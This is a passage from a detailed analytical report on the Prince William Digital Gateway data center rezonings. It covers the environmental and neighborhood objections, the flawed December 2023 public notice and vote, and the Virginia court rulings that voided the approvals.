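Staff also learned from the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC) that when developers leave power line routes until later, buildings, parking and roads tend to have taken up most of the site already. The utility then has to run its lines along property boundaries and through the landscaped strips meant to shield neighbors.

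Calabrese replied that Dominion was still engineering its lines. He said QTS would work to keep the lines inside the areas already set aside for development, would replace any protected open space they took, and would put solid walls around its substations. These promises were useful, but replacing trees elsewhere on the site would not help a neighbor who had lost the ones blocking the view.

In a letter to the National Park Service, Representative Suhas Subramanyam (2025) also objected to Dominion's proposal to widen a power line corridor inside the park by more than 100 feet, which would affect about 25 acres. It is unclear how much of that work, if any, the Digital Gateway would have required.

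### Water

Opponents worried about water because data centers can use large amounts of it for cooling, and their roofs and pavement can change how rain reaches streams and wells.

Ann Wheeler, the board's former chair, answered the first concern by saying that the buildings would use air cooling and would not need much water. Compass also promised not to cool its buildings with groundwater or stream water. That promise did not cover the public water supply, which the campus would have connected to. The county's water utility was still studying how much capacity the campus would need and did not expect to finish until January 2024, a month after the vote.

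Air cooling probably would have kept water use low, but it would not have solved the neighbors' other problems, since the fans and chillers that replace evaporating water make much of a data center's noise.

Runoff was a more serious concern. Compass's plan allowed development to cover up to 61 percent of its land, much of it then fields and forest. Rohrer, who worked for a civil engineering firm, testified that hard surfaces would let less rain soak into the ground and that polluted runoff could reach the aquifers feeding his well. Jeffrey Jensen, another neighbor, had the same fear.

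Both mechanisms are real, but neither man's testimony included a measurement or model of the effect on his well. The developers' plan to connect the campus to public water might have helped a little, because Compass would have stopped using most of the existing wells on its land.

Streams on the site flow toward Bull Run and eventually the Occoquan Reservoir, which supplies drinking water to much of Northern Virginia. Compass promised stormwater controls stricter than the county's minimum, including on-site treatment to achieve 80 percent of its required phosphorus reductions. It also offered to help water agencies expand monitoring on two streams that cross its land, Little Bull Run and Lick Branch.

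County staff thought the stormwater promises were adequate overall, but they objected to letting Compass put ponds in streams that flow all year. The risk to the reservoir was plausible, especially during the years of earthmoving, but a measurable decline in its water quality remained a forecast.

### The Rural Crescent and home values

Pageland Lane lay in the Rural Crescent, an area where the county had tried to hold back suburban growth since 1998. The county generally allowed no more than one house per ten acres there and limited the extension of public sewers. Jensen testified that he and his wife had moved there in 2008 to retire in "a protected rural area." The residents who sued in 2024 described their surroundings as "a rare island of rural living in Northern Virginia."

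That protection was a county policy that a later board could change, and the 2022 plan amendment changed it for Pageland Lane. The landowners who wanted to sell thought the area was no longer rural, while their neighbors had bought homes expecting the old policy to last. Both groups had reason to expect to lose something from the county's choice.

Calabrese argued instead that building the campus would protect nature better than leaving the land alone. Nearly all of the corridor was private, and its owners had made no binding promises to preserve its forests. The developers would plant trees, build more than nine miles of trails and keep at least 30 percent of their land as protected open space.

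That 30 percent included newly planted land, but the plan amendment's goal was to keep 30 percent of the corridor as natural open space, meaning existing forest, wetland and similar habitat. According to the county's figures, the three applications fell short of that goal in November 2023.

| | Acres | Share of the 1,760 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Existing natural land | 565 | 32.1% |
| Natural land the developers proposed to keep | 309 | 17.5% |
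| Land they proposed to restore | 233 | 13.3% |

The developers would have given up protection for about 256 acres of existing natural land, and new trees would have taken decades to replace mature forest. The goal was very hard to meet because it required keeping almost all the natural land on the three sites. This was still one of the best-documented objections to the campus because it was based on the developers' own plans.

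Neighbors also expected their homes to lose value. "Because who wants to live next to that?" Pyle asked at trial. In an earlier lawsuit, residents said that local real estate agents had noticed resistance from buyers and that two potential buyers had chosen other communities over Oak Valley because of the project. Raphael found the fear of lower prices reasonable, which helped establish the neighbors' right to sue.

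Homeowners' fear of falling prices was reasonable, but two lost buyers cannot show what happened to prices across a neighborhood. The effect could also have varied by property. Noise and views of the data centers would have made a house less pleasant to live in, but land that had a chance of being rezoned for data centers might have become more valuable. Homeowners in settled neighborhoods such as Oak Valley had little prospect of that gain.

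### Why county planners recommended denial

The county's planners recommended in October 2023 that the board reject all three rezonings, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William County planning staff recommends denial of entire PW Digital Gateway* (2023). They repeated the recommendation in December, after the developers had revised their proposals.

The Prince William County Planning Office's *Comprehensive Plan Amendment #CPA2021-00004, PW Digital Gateway* (2022) included a resolution recommending the amendment. In their November 2023 report on the Compass application, staff said the land on Pageland Lane was well suited to data centers because of its power and fiber-optic lines. They found the application consistent with seven sections of the county's plan, including land use, economic development and drinking water, but inconsistent with five: design, historic resources, the environment,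 electrical infrastructure and transportation.

Staff mainly objected that Compass wanted approval with too many important details unsettled. Its proposal did not fix where the buildings would go, how many there would be or what they would look like. It left the power line routes open and allowed many exceptions to its promises about trees and landscaping. It also let county officials approve later changes, including extra height, without another public vote. Staff thought elected supervisors should decide on those changes.

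Data Center Dynamics reported that Compass said it was disappointed but had amended its application in response. Both developers also answered the December objections in writing the day before the board's hearing. Compass Datacenters (2023) sent revised proffers with its reply.

QTS replied at greater length, addressing the objections one by one. Calabrese argued that county law did not require building footprints on the main zoning plan, and that QTS had promised to follow the layouts in a separate design document anyway. He added that "speculation regarding future interpretations is not a reasonable basis for denial."

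QTS had by then largely addressed the substance of the complaint about building layouts. The staff's case was stronger against Compass, whose August proposal let it change both the number and size of its buildings. Neither company had resolved the uncertainty about power lines, and the board could not tell from promises to cooperate with Dominion what it was approving.

The Planning Commission, an appointed body that advises the board, agreed with the staff. It recommended denial on November 9 after almost 24 hours of presentations, questions and public comment, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William Planning Commission recommends denial of PW Digital Gateway data center* (2023). Data Center Dynamics reported that commissioners were also unhappy that QTS had answered the staff's October report with extensive revisions only a week before they met.

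The planning commission voted five to three to recommend denial, but this was less of a defeat for the developers than it appeared. Republicans had wanted to defer the applications, which would have delayed them. Bristow Beat's *Prince William Planning Commission Denies Recommendation for PW Digital Gateway Applications* pointed out that a recommendation of denial let the applications go straight to the board. The board was free to ignore the recommendation.

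## The December 2023 vote and the missed newspaper advertisement

The board had to advertise a public hearing before it could vote on the rezonings. It scheduled the hearing for Tuesday, December 12, 2023, and planned to publish notices in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5. The first notice never ran because nobody at the county confirmed the order. The board kept the hearing date, published three notices on other days, and approved the rezonings on the afternoon of December 13. The dates of those notices broke the notice rules, and the county broke a separate rule by not having the draft ordinances ready for the public to read when the notices appeared.

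### The rules

Section 15.2-2204(A) of the Virginia Code sets out the notice a locality must give before it changes its zoning. Prince William County's zoning ordinance had similar rules and barred the board from approving a rezoning until the county had given that notice.

The state and county rules once matched. Then the state legislature, seeking to standardize public notices, replaced one of its timing rules effective July 1, 2023. The old rule required a hearing to take place between five and 21 days after the second notice. Under the new rule, the first notice could appear no more than 14 days before the locality intended to adopt the ordinance. The county had last revised its version in 2018, so it still contained the old rule in December. Raphael held that the county had to obey both rules because it was possible to do so.

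A county had to publish the two notices at least six days apart and hold the hearing at least five days after the second notice but no more than 14 days after the first. If the notices ran a week apart, the hearing had to fall 12 to 14 days after the first, so a county that missed its first publication date by more than a day or two would usually have to move the hearing.

Neither set of rules required the county to print the whole ordinance in the newspaper. If the county left the text out, it had to state in the notice where readers could examine the ordinance.

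### The missed confirmation

The board's clerk emailed the notice and the two publication dates to the Post shortly after noon on Monday, November 20. Two hours later, the Post quoted a price of $7,509.48 and warned that saved ads "will not run unless they are scheduled and submitted." Two minutes after that, it wrote again to ask for confirmation by 3 p.m. the next day, but the clerk did not reply in time.

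After no notice ran on November 28, the county ran notices on Saturday, December 2, Tuesday, December 5, and Saturday, December 9. The table shows whether the planned and actual dates met each rule. The actual dates have two columns because the county argued that the December 9 notice could count as the second notice.

| Rule | Source | Planned: Nov. 28 and Dec. 5 | Actual: Dec. 2 and Dec. 5 | Actual: Dec. 2 and Dec. 9 |
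|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices in two successive weeks | State and county | Met | Not met | Met on dates alone |
| At least six days between notices | State and county | Met (7 days) | Not met (3 days) | Met (7 days) |
| First notice no more than 14 days before the hearing | State | Met (14 days) | Met (10 days) | Met (10 days) |
| Hearing at least five days after the second notice | County | Met (7 days) | Met (7 days) | Not met (3 days) |
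| Draft text available when the notices ran | State and county | Not met if the drafts still arrived on Dec. 7 | Not met | Not met on Dec. 2 |

The planned dates met every timing rule, although the first notice would have run on the earliest day the state allowed. The board actually voted on December 13, 15 days after November 28, but that probably would not have mattered because the state counted back from the day the locality intended to adopt the ordinance.

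The actual notice dates did not meet the requirements. The notices on December 2 and 5 were too close together. The county and the developers replied that the state required notice "at least twice," so an extra notice in between should not invalidate two others that ran a week apart. Otherwise, they pointed out, a county that advertised every day for two weeks would break the six-day rule. Raphael thought this argument had "logical force" but did not need to rule on it, because the December 9 notice ran only three days before the hearing and the county's ordinance required five.

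The county also argued that the state had overridden the five-day rule by dropping it from the state code. Raphael disagreed, writing that a county could follow both sets of rules and that Prince William's original plan would have done so.

The county might therefore have met the timing rules if it had updated its ordinance in time. It made the update in November 2024, replacing its own notice rules with a reference to the state's. *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), an analysis by the Virginia law firm Williams Mullen, reports that a 2025 law loosened the state's rules by removing the six-day gap and requiring only that the second notice run at least five days before the hearing. Notices on December 2 and 5 would probably satisfy the new rule.

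### The missing drafts

The rule about the draft text was a bigger problem for the county, because better-timed newspaper notices would not have solved it. The notices directed readers to the clerk's office, where the proposed ordinances and other documents "will be available for review by the public."

Kara Klaas testified at the later trial that she visited the office on December 4, showed the staff the December 2 notice and asked for the documents. The clerk and the deputy clerk told her the office would not have them until December 7. The clerk testified that she first received the proposed ordinances on December 7, in the agenda package for the meeting.

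The county and the developers argued that a notice only had to tell people where the drafts would eventually be, and that the county could give the drafts to the public when it gave them to the supervisors. They also argued that the developers' applications had been available online and at the planning office throughout. At the appeal hearing, their lawyer said instead that the drafts had been in the clerk's office on December 2, but the pages of the trial record that the lawyer cited did not support this.

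Raphael rejected these arguments. A locality can print an ordinance in full or refer readers to a copy. Printing it in full requires a finished text, so he read the second option as a way to save newspaper space, not as permission to finish the draft later. Under the county's reading, a board could keep a draft from the public until the day before the hearing. The applications did not satisfy the notice requirement either, because they were in a different office and were not the ordinances the board proposed to adopt.

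The statute set no explicit deadline for having the drafts ready, but Raphael's reading makes better sense of it. In 2023 the legislature had also stopped requiring notices to summarize the proposal, so someone who saw a notice needed the draft to find out what the board might approve.

Because of the delay, residents had five days to read the drafts before the hearing, instead of the ten they would have had from December 2. Planning staff issued updated reports on December 7 that totaled thousands of pages, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors approve PW Digital Gateway* (2023).

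Before advertising, the county needed only the proposed ordinances and the proffers that would become part of them, not the finished reports. Much of that material already existed. *PWDG falls short of the CPA and Zoning Ordinance* (Butler, Bolthouse and Studholme, 2023), a letter to the board from three environmental groups, cited revised proffers from Compass dated November 28 and from QTS dated November 29. The county could probably have put drafts in the clerk's office by December 2 if it had realized that it had to.

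The original plan had the same weakness, because the notices on November 28 and December 5 would both have appeared before the drafts were available. When Raphael wrote that the plan would have complied with the rules, he was discussing the timing of the notices. Unless staff had released the drafts earlier, the approval would have been open to challenge even if the clerk had answered the Post on time. Bloomberg Law blamed a "clerical error" for upending the project. The missed email was such an error, but the drafts were late because the county ordinarily released documents with the agenda.

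### What the board knew

County Attorney Michelle Robl apparently warned about the notices well before the hearing. Mac Haddow, the president of the Oak Valley Homeowners Association, said he had obtained an email that Robl wrote on November 30. According to Haddow, she acknowledged the error and recommended that the county advertise again and hold a new hearing. He also said the email described the developers as "willing to accept the risk" of a lawsuit (Potomac Local, *Court Ruling Draws Fire from Oak Valley HOA Over Ignored Citizen Input*, 2025).

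Jeanine Lawson, then the Brentsville district supervisor, gave a similar account in Potomac Local's *Roem, Lawson Push Supervisors to Drop Digital Gateway Appeal*. Lawson recalled that Robl had warned of "significant risk" in a memo and in closed session. Lawson and Haddow both opposed the project, but Lawson was on the board and heard the advice directly.

After the appeal ruling, Haddow said the county attorney had "failed to properly address these fatal legal defects" before the vote, according to *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project* (Andrews, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the email he had described earlier. If his earlier account was right, Robl gave the board sound advice and the majority decided not to take it.

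Chap Petersen, a state senator and lawyer working with opponents in the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, also wrote to Ann Wheeler just before the hearing that the county had to postpone it. Petersen had used a public records request to get the county's emails with the Post, and he argued that the county was at fault for the missing notice. He copied the governor and both of Virginia's U.S. senators, according to Bristow Beat's *Citizen group alleges PW County provided insufficient notice of Digital Gateway rezoning* (2023).

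Butler, Bolthouse and Studholme made the same point about timing in their letter of December 11, and raised other legal objections. The developers had left building locations off their main zoning plans without asking for the waiver that county staff said they needed. The county code also required developers to promise "strict accordance" with their proffers, but QTS had promised only "substantial conformance" and Compass only "accordance." The letter did not mention the missing drafts. The board therefore had clear warning that its dates were wrong, but less reason to know that the drafts were missing.

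### The 27-hour meeting

People began lining up at 4:30 a.m. on December 12 for a meeting that started at 10. WUSA9, a Washington television station, reported that more than 300 people signed up to speak, while the Prince William Times (2023) reported more than 200.

The board went into closed session almost immediately to discuss "probable litigation" with its lawyers. When it returned, Weir moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, saying this would avoid the expected lawsuit. The motion failed five to three, with the board's Democrats voting against it and its Republicans in favor.

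The developers' lawyers and the county's planners then spent about six hours presenting the three rezonings. Weir and Lawson questioned them at such length that the board voted to limit supervisors' time for questions. More than 17 hours of public comment followed. One woman sang a song against the project, and the applause led Wheeler to call a recess.

Early on December 13, while residents were still speaking, the developers submitted revised proffers, so many residents had commented on terms that were then changed. When Lawson asked about the revisions before the vote, staff said they had not been able to vet them thoroughly. The late revisions were not among the defects that voided the approval. Virginia lets a board accept amended proffers after a hearing has begun, as long as the changes do not materially affect the overall proposal.

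By then the outcome depended on Kenny Boddye, the Democrat who represented the Occoquan district. Weir moved to deny all three rezonings. Boddye and the Republicans voted for the motion, but it failed in a four-to-four tie. If Boddye had also voted against approving the rezonings, a second tie would have blocked the project.

Boddye was concerned about the southernmost land, which was closest to the battlefield and Conway Robinson forest. QTS agreed to his last-minute request to build less on part of that land, and he then abstained from the vote, according to DCist's *Prince William Board of County Supervisors approve Digital Gateway plan*. Even after the reduction, QTS could build more on its southern land than it had asked for in 2022.

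Victor Angry's motion to approve all three rezonings passed four to three. Wheeler, Angry, Andrea Bailey and Margaret Franklin voted for it, while Weir, Lawson and Yesli Vega voted against. The board adjourned at 1:14 p.m.

### When the board could have met lawfully

Supporters had a political reason not to wait. Potomac Local News reported that Wheeler had lost her party's primary and that Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the project, would take over as chair on January 1. Bristow Beat wrote that a postponed hearing could not take place until January 19, but the advertising rules did not require that long a delay.

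No court worked out a replacement date. The dates below are this report's own calculations from the rules, and they depend on how quickly the Post could print a new notice. The Post wanted confirmation of the November 28 notice a week ahead, though that week included Thanksgiving. The county published its replacement notice in the paper by December 2, four days after the missed date. A lead time of four to seven days therefore seems realistic.

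The calculation assumes that the two notices would have run seven days apart and that each would have named the new hearing date. The hearing could then have taken place from five days after the second notice until 14 days after the first.

| What the county would have done | First notice | Second notice | Possible hearing dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered after the missed notice and had drafts ready by Dec. 2 | Dec. 2 | Dec. 9 | Dec. 14–16 |
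| Reordered on Nov. 30, with drafts ready on Dec. 7 | Dec. 7 | Dec. 14 | Dec. 19–21 |
| Postponed on Dec. 12, with four days' lead time | Dec. 16 | Dec. 23 | Dec. 28–30 |
| Postponed on Dec. 12, with seven days' lead time | Dec. 19 | Dec. 26 | Dec. 31–Jan. 2 |

Given when the drafts were ready, the earliest lawful date was Tuesday, December 19. The county would have had to order the new notices around November 30, the day Haddow says Robl recommended doing so. The board already had a meeting at 2 p.m. on December 19, according to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Meeting* (2023). A one-week delay would have met the advertising rules and still let the same supervisors vote.

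The delay could have been even shorter, at two days, if the drafts had been ready sooner. The county paid for notices on December 2 and December 9 anyway, and it could have used them to advertise a hearing on Thursday, December 14, if the clerk had held the drafts from December 2.

By the time Weir made his motion, the choice was harder because the first possible date was December 28, between Christmas and New Year's Day. A slower response from the Post would have pushed it to New Year's Eve. Supporters also needed all four of their votes, since Boddye was abstaining and losing any of them would have produced a three-to-three tie. A lawful vote by the old board was still possible in theory, but the majority had good reason to doubt that it could manage one.

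At the appeal hearing, the developers' lawyer gave a different reason for not waiting. A county ordinance gave the board one year to act on a rezoning application unless the applicant agreed to more time. Bristow Beat reported that QTS had asked Wheeler to schedule the board's hearing before the end of 2023. Raphael rejected the one-year argument at the appeal hearing because the developers had raised it too late and because the year restarted whenever a developer changed its application. All three applications had changed after the Planning Commission's hearing in November, so the board had until about November 2024.

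### Who was at fault for the missing notice

The county's best hope in court was a clause the legislature added in 2022 to protect localities from newspapers' mistakes. Under the clause, a locality that submits "a correct and timely notice request" still meets the state's notice rules if the newspaper fails to publish the notice or misprints it. The notice must then run in the next available edition of a local newspaper. One of the bill's supporters told a House committee that localities should not be "punished because a newspaper is negligent."

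Two judges of the same county court reached opposite conclusions about whether the provision applied. On October 31, 2024, Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed, before trial, the first lawsuit, which nearby residents and the American Battlefield Trust had brought. He agreed that the county had broken its own ordinance, but he ruled from the documents that the clerk had sent the Post a correct and timely request and the Post had failed to publish the advertisement. According to Kraft's *Digital Gateway lawsuit dismissed in Prince William Circuit Court*, he also held that the state's saving provision overrode the county's ordinance. Hudson said the replacement dates had required a "tortured analysis."

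Petersen, who represented the residents, objected that nobody from the Post had testified. He told reporters that the documents showed that the notice had not run, but not why.

Judge Kimberly Irving, who heard the Oak Valley lawsuit, shared that concern. She decided that the documents alone could not settle who was responsible and held a five-day trial in June 2025. Three Post employees testified that they would not send an ad to print until the customer had confirmed the proof. The Oak Valley side also produced other emails in which the Post clearly told the clerk whether it had accepted an ad. The Post had refused the clerk's request for a sworn statement accepting blame.

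Irving found that the county was at fault and could not use the saving provision. The Washington Times (2025) reported that she issued the 18-page ruling on August 7.

On appeal, the county and the developers argued that fault was irrelevant because a newspaper "fails to publish" a notice whenever the notice does not appear. They had a reasonable case on the wording. The clerk had sent a request eight days before the publication date, and the provision did not mention confirmation.

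But the Post had told the clerk in writing that the ad would not run without another step, so it is hard to call the request complete, let alone timely. The county's reading would also have protected a locality that simply missed a newspaper's deadline. Raphael concluded that the provision required some fault or mistake by the newspaper, and he accepted Irving's finding that the Post had made none.

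He also ruled that Hudson should not have dismissed the first lawsuit. At that stage a judge must generally accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations, and the residents had alleged that the county never completed the purchase. The documents did not disprove this, and Raphael thought they tended to support it.

Even if the Post had been to blame, the county might still have lost. The replacement notice ran four days after the missed one, and the Post is a daily newspaper, so the county would have had to show that December 2 was the "next available edition." The saving provision also covered only the state's notice rules, so the county would have needed the court to extend it to the local ordinance, which had no such clause. Raphael did not decide either question.

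## Whether the mistake should have voided the approval

The county and the developers argued that people plainly knew about the hearing despite the notice problems. Hundreds signed up to speak, and public comment lasted more than 17 hours. On this view, the courts threw out an approval covering 1,760 acres over a technicality.

To overcome that argument, the residents had to show that they lived close enough to the project to have a right to sue, and that the advertising rules protected even people who had found out about the hearing some other way. Raphael ruled for them on both points. Past decisions of the Supreme Court of Virginia then left him little choice about the penalty.

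### Who could sue

To challenge a rezoning in a Virginia court, someone who does not own the rezoned land must have standing, the right to bring a case. The person must own or occupy property within or close to the rezoned land and face a particular harm that the general public does not share. The harm need not have happened yet.

Judge Irving measured each plaintiff's distance from the edge of the Digital Gateway as a whole. She found that 10 of the 12 plaintiffs had standing and let them challenge all three rezonings. Raphael ruled that this was a mistake because the board had adopted three separate ordinances. Living near the land rezoned by one ordinance did not give a neighbor the right to challenge another whose land was too far away to affect her. He compared the case to *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that taxpayers' standing to challenge a carmaker's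 local tax breaks did not let them challenge its state tax breaks.

Raphael therefore went through the evidence again, one rezoning at a time, and found at least one qualified plaintiff for each.

| Rezoning | Plaintiff | Distance from the rezoned land |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | Cameron Rohrer | 130 feet |
| Compass | Jeffrey Jensen, Jose Medina, John Bradshaw and the Oak Valley Homeowners Association | Within 500 feet |
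| Compass | Gabrielle Pyle | 1,650 feet |
| Compass | Michael Donegan | 1,820 feet |
| Digital Gateway South | Stephanie Chartrand | 986 feet |
| Digital Gateway North | Jose Medina | About 1,300 feet |

All of these distances were within the 2,000 feet that the Supreme Court of Virginia had accepted in an earlier case. Raphael (2025) cited that case in *Oak Valley Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Prince William County Board of Supervisors*, his ruling on the plan amendment. The neighbors' testimony about noise, views and home values met the second part of the test.

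The county and the developers supplied some of the evidence against themselves. The 500-foot figure came from a list of adjacent owners that Compass's representatives had certified and the defendants introduced at trial. Medina did not know which rezonings were near him, but the defendants wrote in their appeal brief that his property was about 1,300 feet from QTS's northern section. They argued that a dense line of trees stood in between, but Raphael did not consider the trees because nobody had mentioned them at trial.

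A lawsuit needs only one qualified plaintiff, so in this case each of QTS's two rezonings was voided because a single neighbor was qualified to challenge it. Without Chartrand, the Oak Valley group could not have challenged the southern rezoning, though the residents in the other lawsuit might still have done so.

The harm required for standing can be small. In a 2025 pipeline case, the Court of Appeals granted standing to a woman who would lose the use of her driveway during working hours for up to a week. The law firm Williams Mullen advised developers of large industrial projects to assume that their opponents will be able to sue.

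The county and the developers also argued that a resident who knew about the hearing should have to show how the faulty advertising had hurt him. Raphael relied on a 2023 Supreme Court of Virginia decision to reject this. People whom a decision would harm can challenge the flawed procedure behind it, even if the flaw affected everyone equally. They do not have to prove that a proper procedure would have changed the vote, which residents could almost never do. A different outcome was at least plausible here, since the board had approved the rezonings by one vote and was about to get a new chair.

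### Whether knowing about the hearing was enough

The state law that the county broke requires two kinds of notice. Subsection A covers newspaper advertisements for the general public. Subsection B requires the locality to send letters to certain property owners at least five days before the hearing.

Subsection B also contains a waiver. A person who actually knew about the hearing, or took an active part in it, cannot challenge the result because a letter never arrived. The board and the developers argued that this waiver excused bad advertising as well. They pointed out that it refers to notice required by "this section," not "this subsection," and they relied on two earlier cases.

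In *Norfolk 102 v. City of Norfolk* (2013), two companies complained of inadequate notice after the city council refused them permission to serve alcohol. The Supreme Court of Virginia ruled that they had known about the meeting and participated, "thus waiving any challenge to the notice based on the statutory provisions." In *Drewry v. Board of Supervisors* (2025), a member of the Surry County board challenged a permit for a methane-gas facility near his agritourism business. He had attended all three hearings he complained about, and the Court of Appeals ruled that he had waived his objection.

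Irving thought these cases required her to accept the county's argument. She ruled for the residents anyway, because she found that Medina, Donegan and Ian Mirkes, three of the ten plaintiffs with standing, had not known about the December 12 hearing. Medina lived within 500 feet of Compass's land, so the large turnout did not mean that everyone with a stake in the vote knew about the hearing.

Raphael reached the same result for a different reason. He held that the waiver covers only letters to individual owners and does not excuse a failure to advertise to the public.

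His best evidence was the statute's wording, which applies the waiver to challenges based on the "failure of the party to receive the written notice" and consistently uses "written notice" for letters and "advertise" for newspapers. The phrase "this section" need not count against this reading, because the law had no subsections when the legislature added the waiver in 1993. A 1997 reorganization added them, and the commission responsible for it said it made no substantive change.

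He also said the two cases differed from this one. The companies in *Norfolk 102* had not complained about advertising, and the advertisements in *Drewry* had met the timing rules. He added that if attending a hearing waived every advertising error, it might even excuse a locality that had not advertised at all.

The county's argument was reasonable, though. The sentence from *Norfolk 102* is broad, and Raphael had described *Drewry* in his 2025 ruling as limiting lawsuits under the notice law to a claimant's "own notice rights." In 2026 he read *Drewry* as only about letters. The later reading still fits the statute better, because people do not "receive" a newspaper advertisement the way they receive a letter.

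The choice between the two judges' approaches mattered most for QTS's southern section. None of the three plaintiffs who were unaware of the hearing lived near that section. Chartrand did, but she had spoken at the hearing. If Raphael was right about standing and Irving was right about the waiver, the Oak Valley lawsuit would have left QTS's southern rezoning in place. Compass's rezoning and QTS's northern one would still have been void because of Medina.

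Newspaper notice also matters more for a project of this size than for a small one. The Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2204. Advertisement of plans, ordinances, etc.; joint public hearings* requires a locality to write to the owners of adjoining land when it rezones 25 or fewer parcels. For a larger rezoning, the locality only has to write to the owners of the land it is rezoning. Compass's rezoning covered 103 parcels, so state law did not guarantee a letter to Rohrer, who lived 130 feet away, although the county may have sent him one.

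Even residents who knew the hearing date could not read the draft ordinances until December 7, and word of mouth could not have given them earlier access.

### Why a notice error voids a rezoning

Virginia courts treat a rezoning adopted without proper notice as void ab initio, meaning it never had legal effect. They do so because the state grants counties and cities their zoning powers on conditions. In *Town of Vinton v. Falcun Corp.* (1983), the Supreme Court of Virginia explained that a local government gains the authority to act on a zoning proposal by following the required steps, including public notice. A board that skips a required step has no power to adopt the ordinance, so a court does not ask whether the error did any harm.

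The court applied this to newspaper timing in *City Council of Alexandria v. Potomac Greens* (1993). Alexandria's planning commission had not advertised its hearing for the required two successive weeks, and the court voided the ordinance that followed.

*Glazebrook v. Board of Supervisors* (2003) extended the rule to what a notice contained. The law then required notices to summarize the proposal, and the county's notices had not done so properly. The court said the law was meant to "generate informed public participation," which required telling people what was proposed as well as when the hearing would be. It voided the amendments without mentioning the county's argument that one challenger knew about the hearings. Raphael took this silence as support for his reading of the waiver, but it is weak evidence because courts often leave arguments unanswered.

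The case closest to the Digital Gateway is probably *Gas Mart v. Board of Supervisors* (2005), which concerned more than 200 legal challenges to new zoning rules in Loudoun County. Loudoun had mailed letters to about 64,000 landowners, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The court still ruled against the county because the board's newspaper notices did not describe the changes well enough. The match is not exact because the letters announced the planning commission's hearings, not the board's later ones.

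In *Berry v. Board of Supervisors* (2023), the court applied the same penalty to a zoning ordinance that a board had adopted in violation of the state's open-meetings law. It was enough that the violation had "potentially limited public participation." The Court of Appeals followed these precedents in *Rebh v. County Board of Arlington County* (2024), a dispute over plans for Pentagon City. According to the opinion on the Virginia Judicial System website, Arlington had published a one-paragraph summary, which the court found inadequate.

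Raphael sat on the Court of Appeals, which cannot overrule the Supreme Court of Virginia. Once he found that the county broke the advertising rules and that the waiver did not apply, he could not impose a milder penalty.

### Whether the rule is too strict

The main objection is that the penalty can be far out of proportion to the mistake. Raphael acknowledged that missing a deadline by a single day voids an ordinance and can disrupt months of planning. The administrative record for the Digital Gateway was more than 66,000 pages long. Investors also cannot safely rely on an approval while a lawsuit is pending, and in this case the appeal ruling came more than two years after the board's vote.

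Three commercial real estate groups and the Home Builders Association of Virginia filed a brief supporting the county and the developers. They repeated the county's point about the extra notice, calling it "absurd" to punish a locality for publishing more than the law required. They also said Irving had faulted the county for not having staff reports ready, though the law did not require that. Raphael replied that they had misread Irving's ruling, which was about the ordinances themselves.

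The rule can do more damage when a locality rewrites its zoning all at once. In 2025, a judge voided Charlottesville's entire new zoning code, according to Information Charlottesville's *Judge Worrell grants default judgement against city, voiding new development code* (2025). The plaintiffs said the city had not complied with two other sections of state zoning law. The city lost by default because it failed to answer their complaint on time.

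Virginia already applies a more forgiving standard when a county wants to abandon a secondary road: the county only has to "substantially" comply with the notice procedures. The county ran three advertisements in the ten days before the very well-attended Digital Gateway hearing, so the dates of its notices might have met that standard, but the missing drafts would have been harder to excuse.

Raphael argued that the road law supports the opposite conclusion, because it shows that the legislature knows how to write a looser standard and chose exact rules for zoning instead. The legislature also kept revising those rules long after the courts had made clear that breaking them would void an ordinance.

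Exact rules are also easier to apply, because a clerk or a developer's lawyer can check compliance against a calendar. Under a looser test, judges would have to decide how much notice was enough and perhaps what each resident had known, as Irving did for ten neighbors. A looser test would also give boards less reason to release documents early. Raphael warned that the county's position on the drafts would "invite sandbagging," or deliberate delay.

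Late disclosure was one of the residents' main complaints. Haddow told Virginia Business that the dispute centered on a lack of transparency, including nondisclosure agreements and effects that were "hidden from us until the very last minute."

The law also limits how long an approval remains at risk. Anyone who wants to challenge a rezoning over notice must sue within 30 days. Both groups of residents did, so QTS and Compass knew by mid-January 2024 that their approvals were in danger, though they did not know how long the courts would take.

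The board can still approve a project after its rezoning is voided, by advertising again, holding another hearing and taking another vote. Haddow told Potomac Local he wanted the board to "just re-advertise, hold the hearing, and vote again." A board that still supported the campus could have repaired the error in about a month. The error had such serious consequences because the board's membership changed before the courts ruled.

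On balance, the strict rule is easier to defend than the looser alternatives. The county could have followed it with little difficulty. The timing of the advertisements is the weakest part of the case against the county, because it probably kept few people away. The missing drafts were a real failure of public notice under almost any sensible rule.

### The challenge that residents lost

The residents' earlier lawsuit, over the plan amendment, shows how little else Virginia law guarantees them at a public hearing.

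That hearing began at 7:30 p.m. on November 1, 2022, and ran through the night. Nearly 240 people spoke. The chair then refused to let a supervisor question staff about the comments, and the board adopted a resolution drafted before the hearing. The Oak Valley association and ten landowners argued that the exhausted supervisors could not have seriously considered what they had heard. They said this made the hearing a "check the box" exercise and the amendment void.

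The county had advertised this hearing properly, on October 18 and 25, and the residents did not claim otherwise. They argued that the duty to hold a hearing implied a duty to "listen to and consider" the comments.

In July 2025 the Court of Appeals ruled against them, in an opinion that Raphael also wrote. The case had not gone to trial, so he assumed that the supervisors really had failed to listen. He found that the residents had standing but that the law required only notice and an opportunity to speak. He reasoned that supervisors, unlike jurors, may arrive with their minds made up and rely on facts that nobody mentioned at the hearing.

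He also thought the proposed duty would be impossible to enforce. He asked whether a short recess before the vote would show that supervisors had considered the comments, whether they could simply declare that they had listened, and whether residents could then sue to prove them wrong. He wrote that voters who felt ignored could remove their representatives at the next election. In December 2025, the Supreme Court of Virginia declined to hear the residents' appeal.

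Residents lost on their claim that the board had ignored them, but won over an advertisement that ran on the wrong day. The two rulings are consistent because judges can check whether a notice ran and whether a document was available, but cannot easily tell whether a supervisor was paying attention. Virginia does not require its officials to listen, so advance notice is one of the few protections that residents can enforce in court. It gives them time to read a proposal and lobby the board before the hearing, when supervisors may be easier to persuade.

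Haddow responded to the loss differently, saying the association would ask the legislature to require boards to consider and document public comments before major land-use decisions.

### How the legislature has changed the rules

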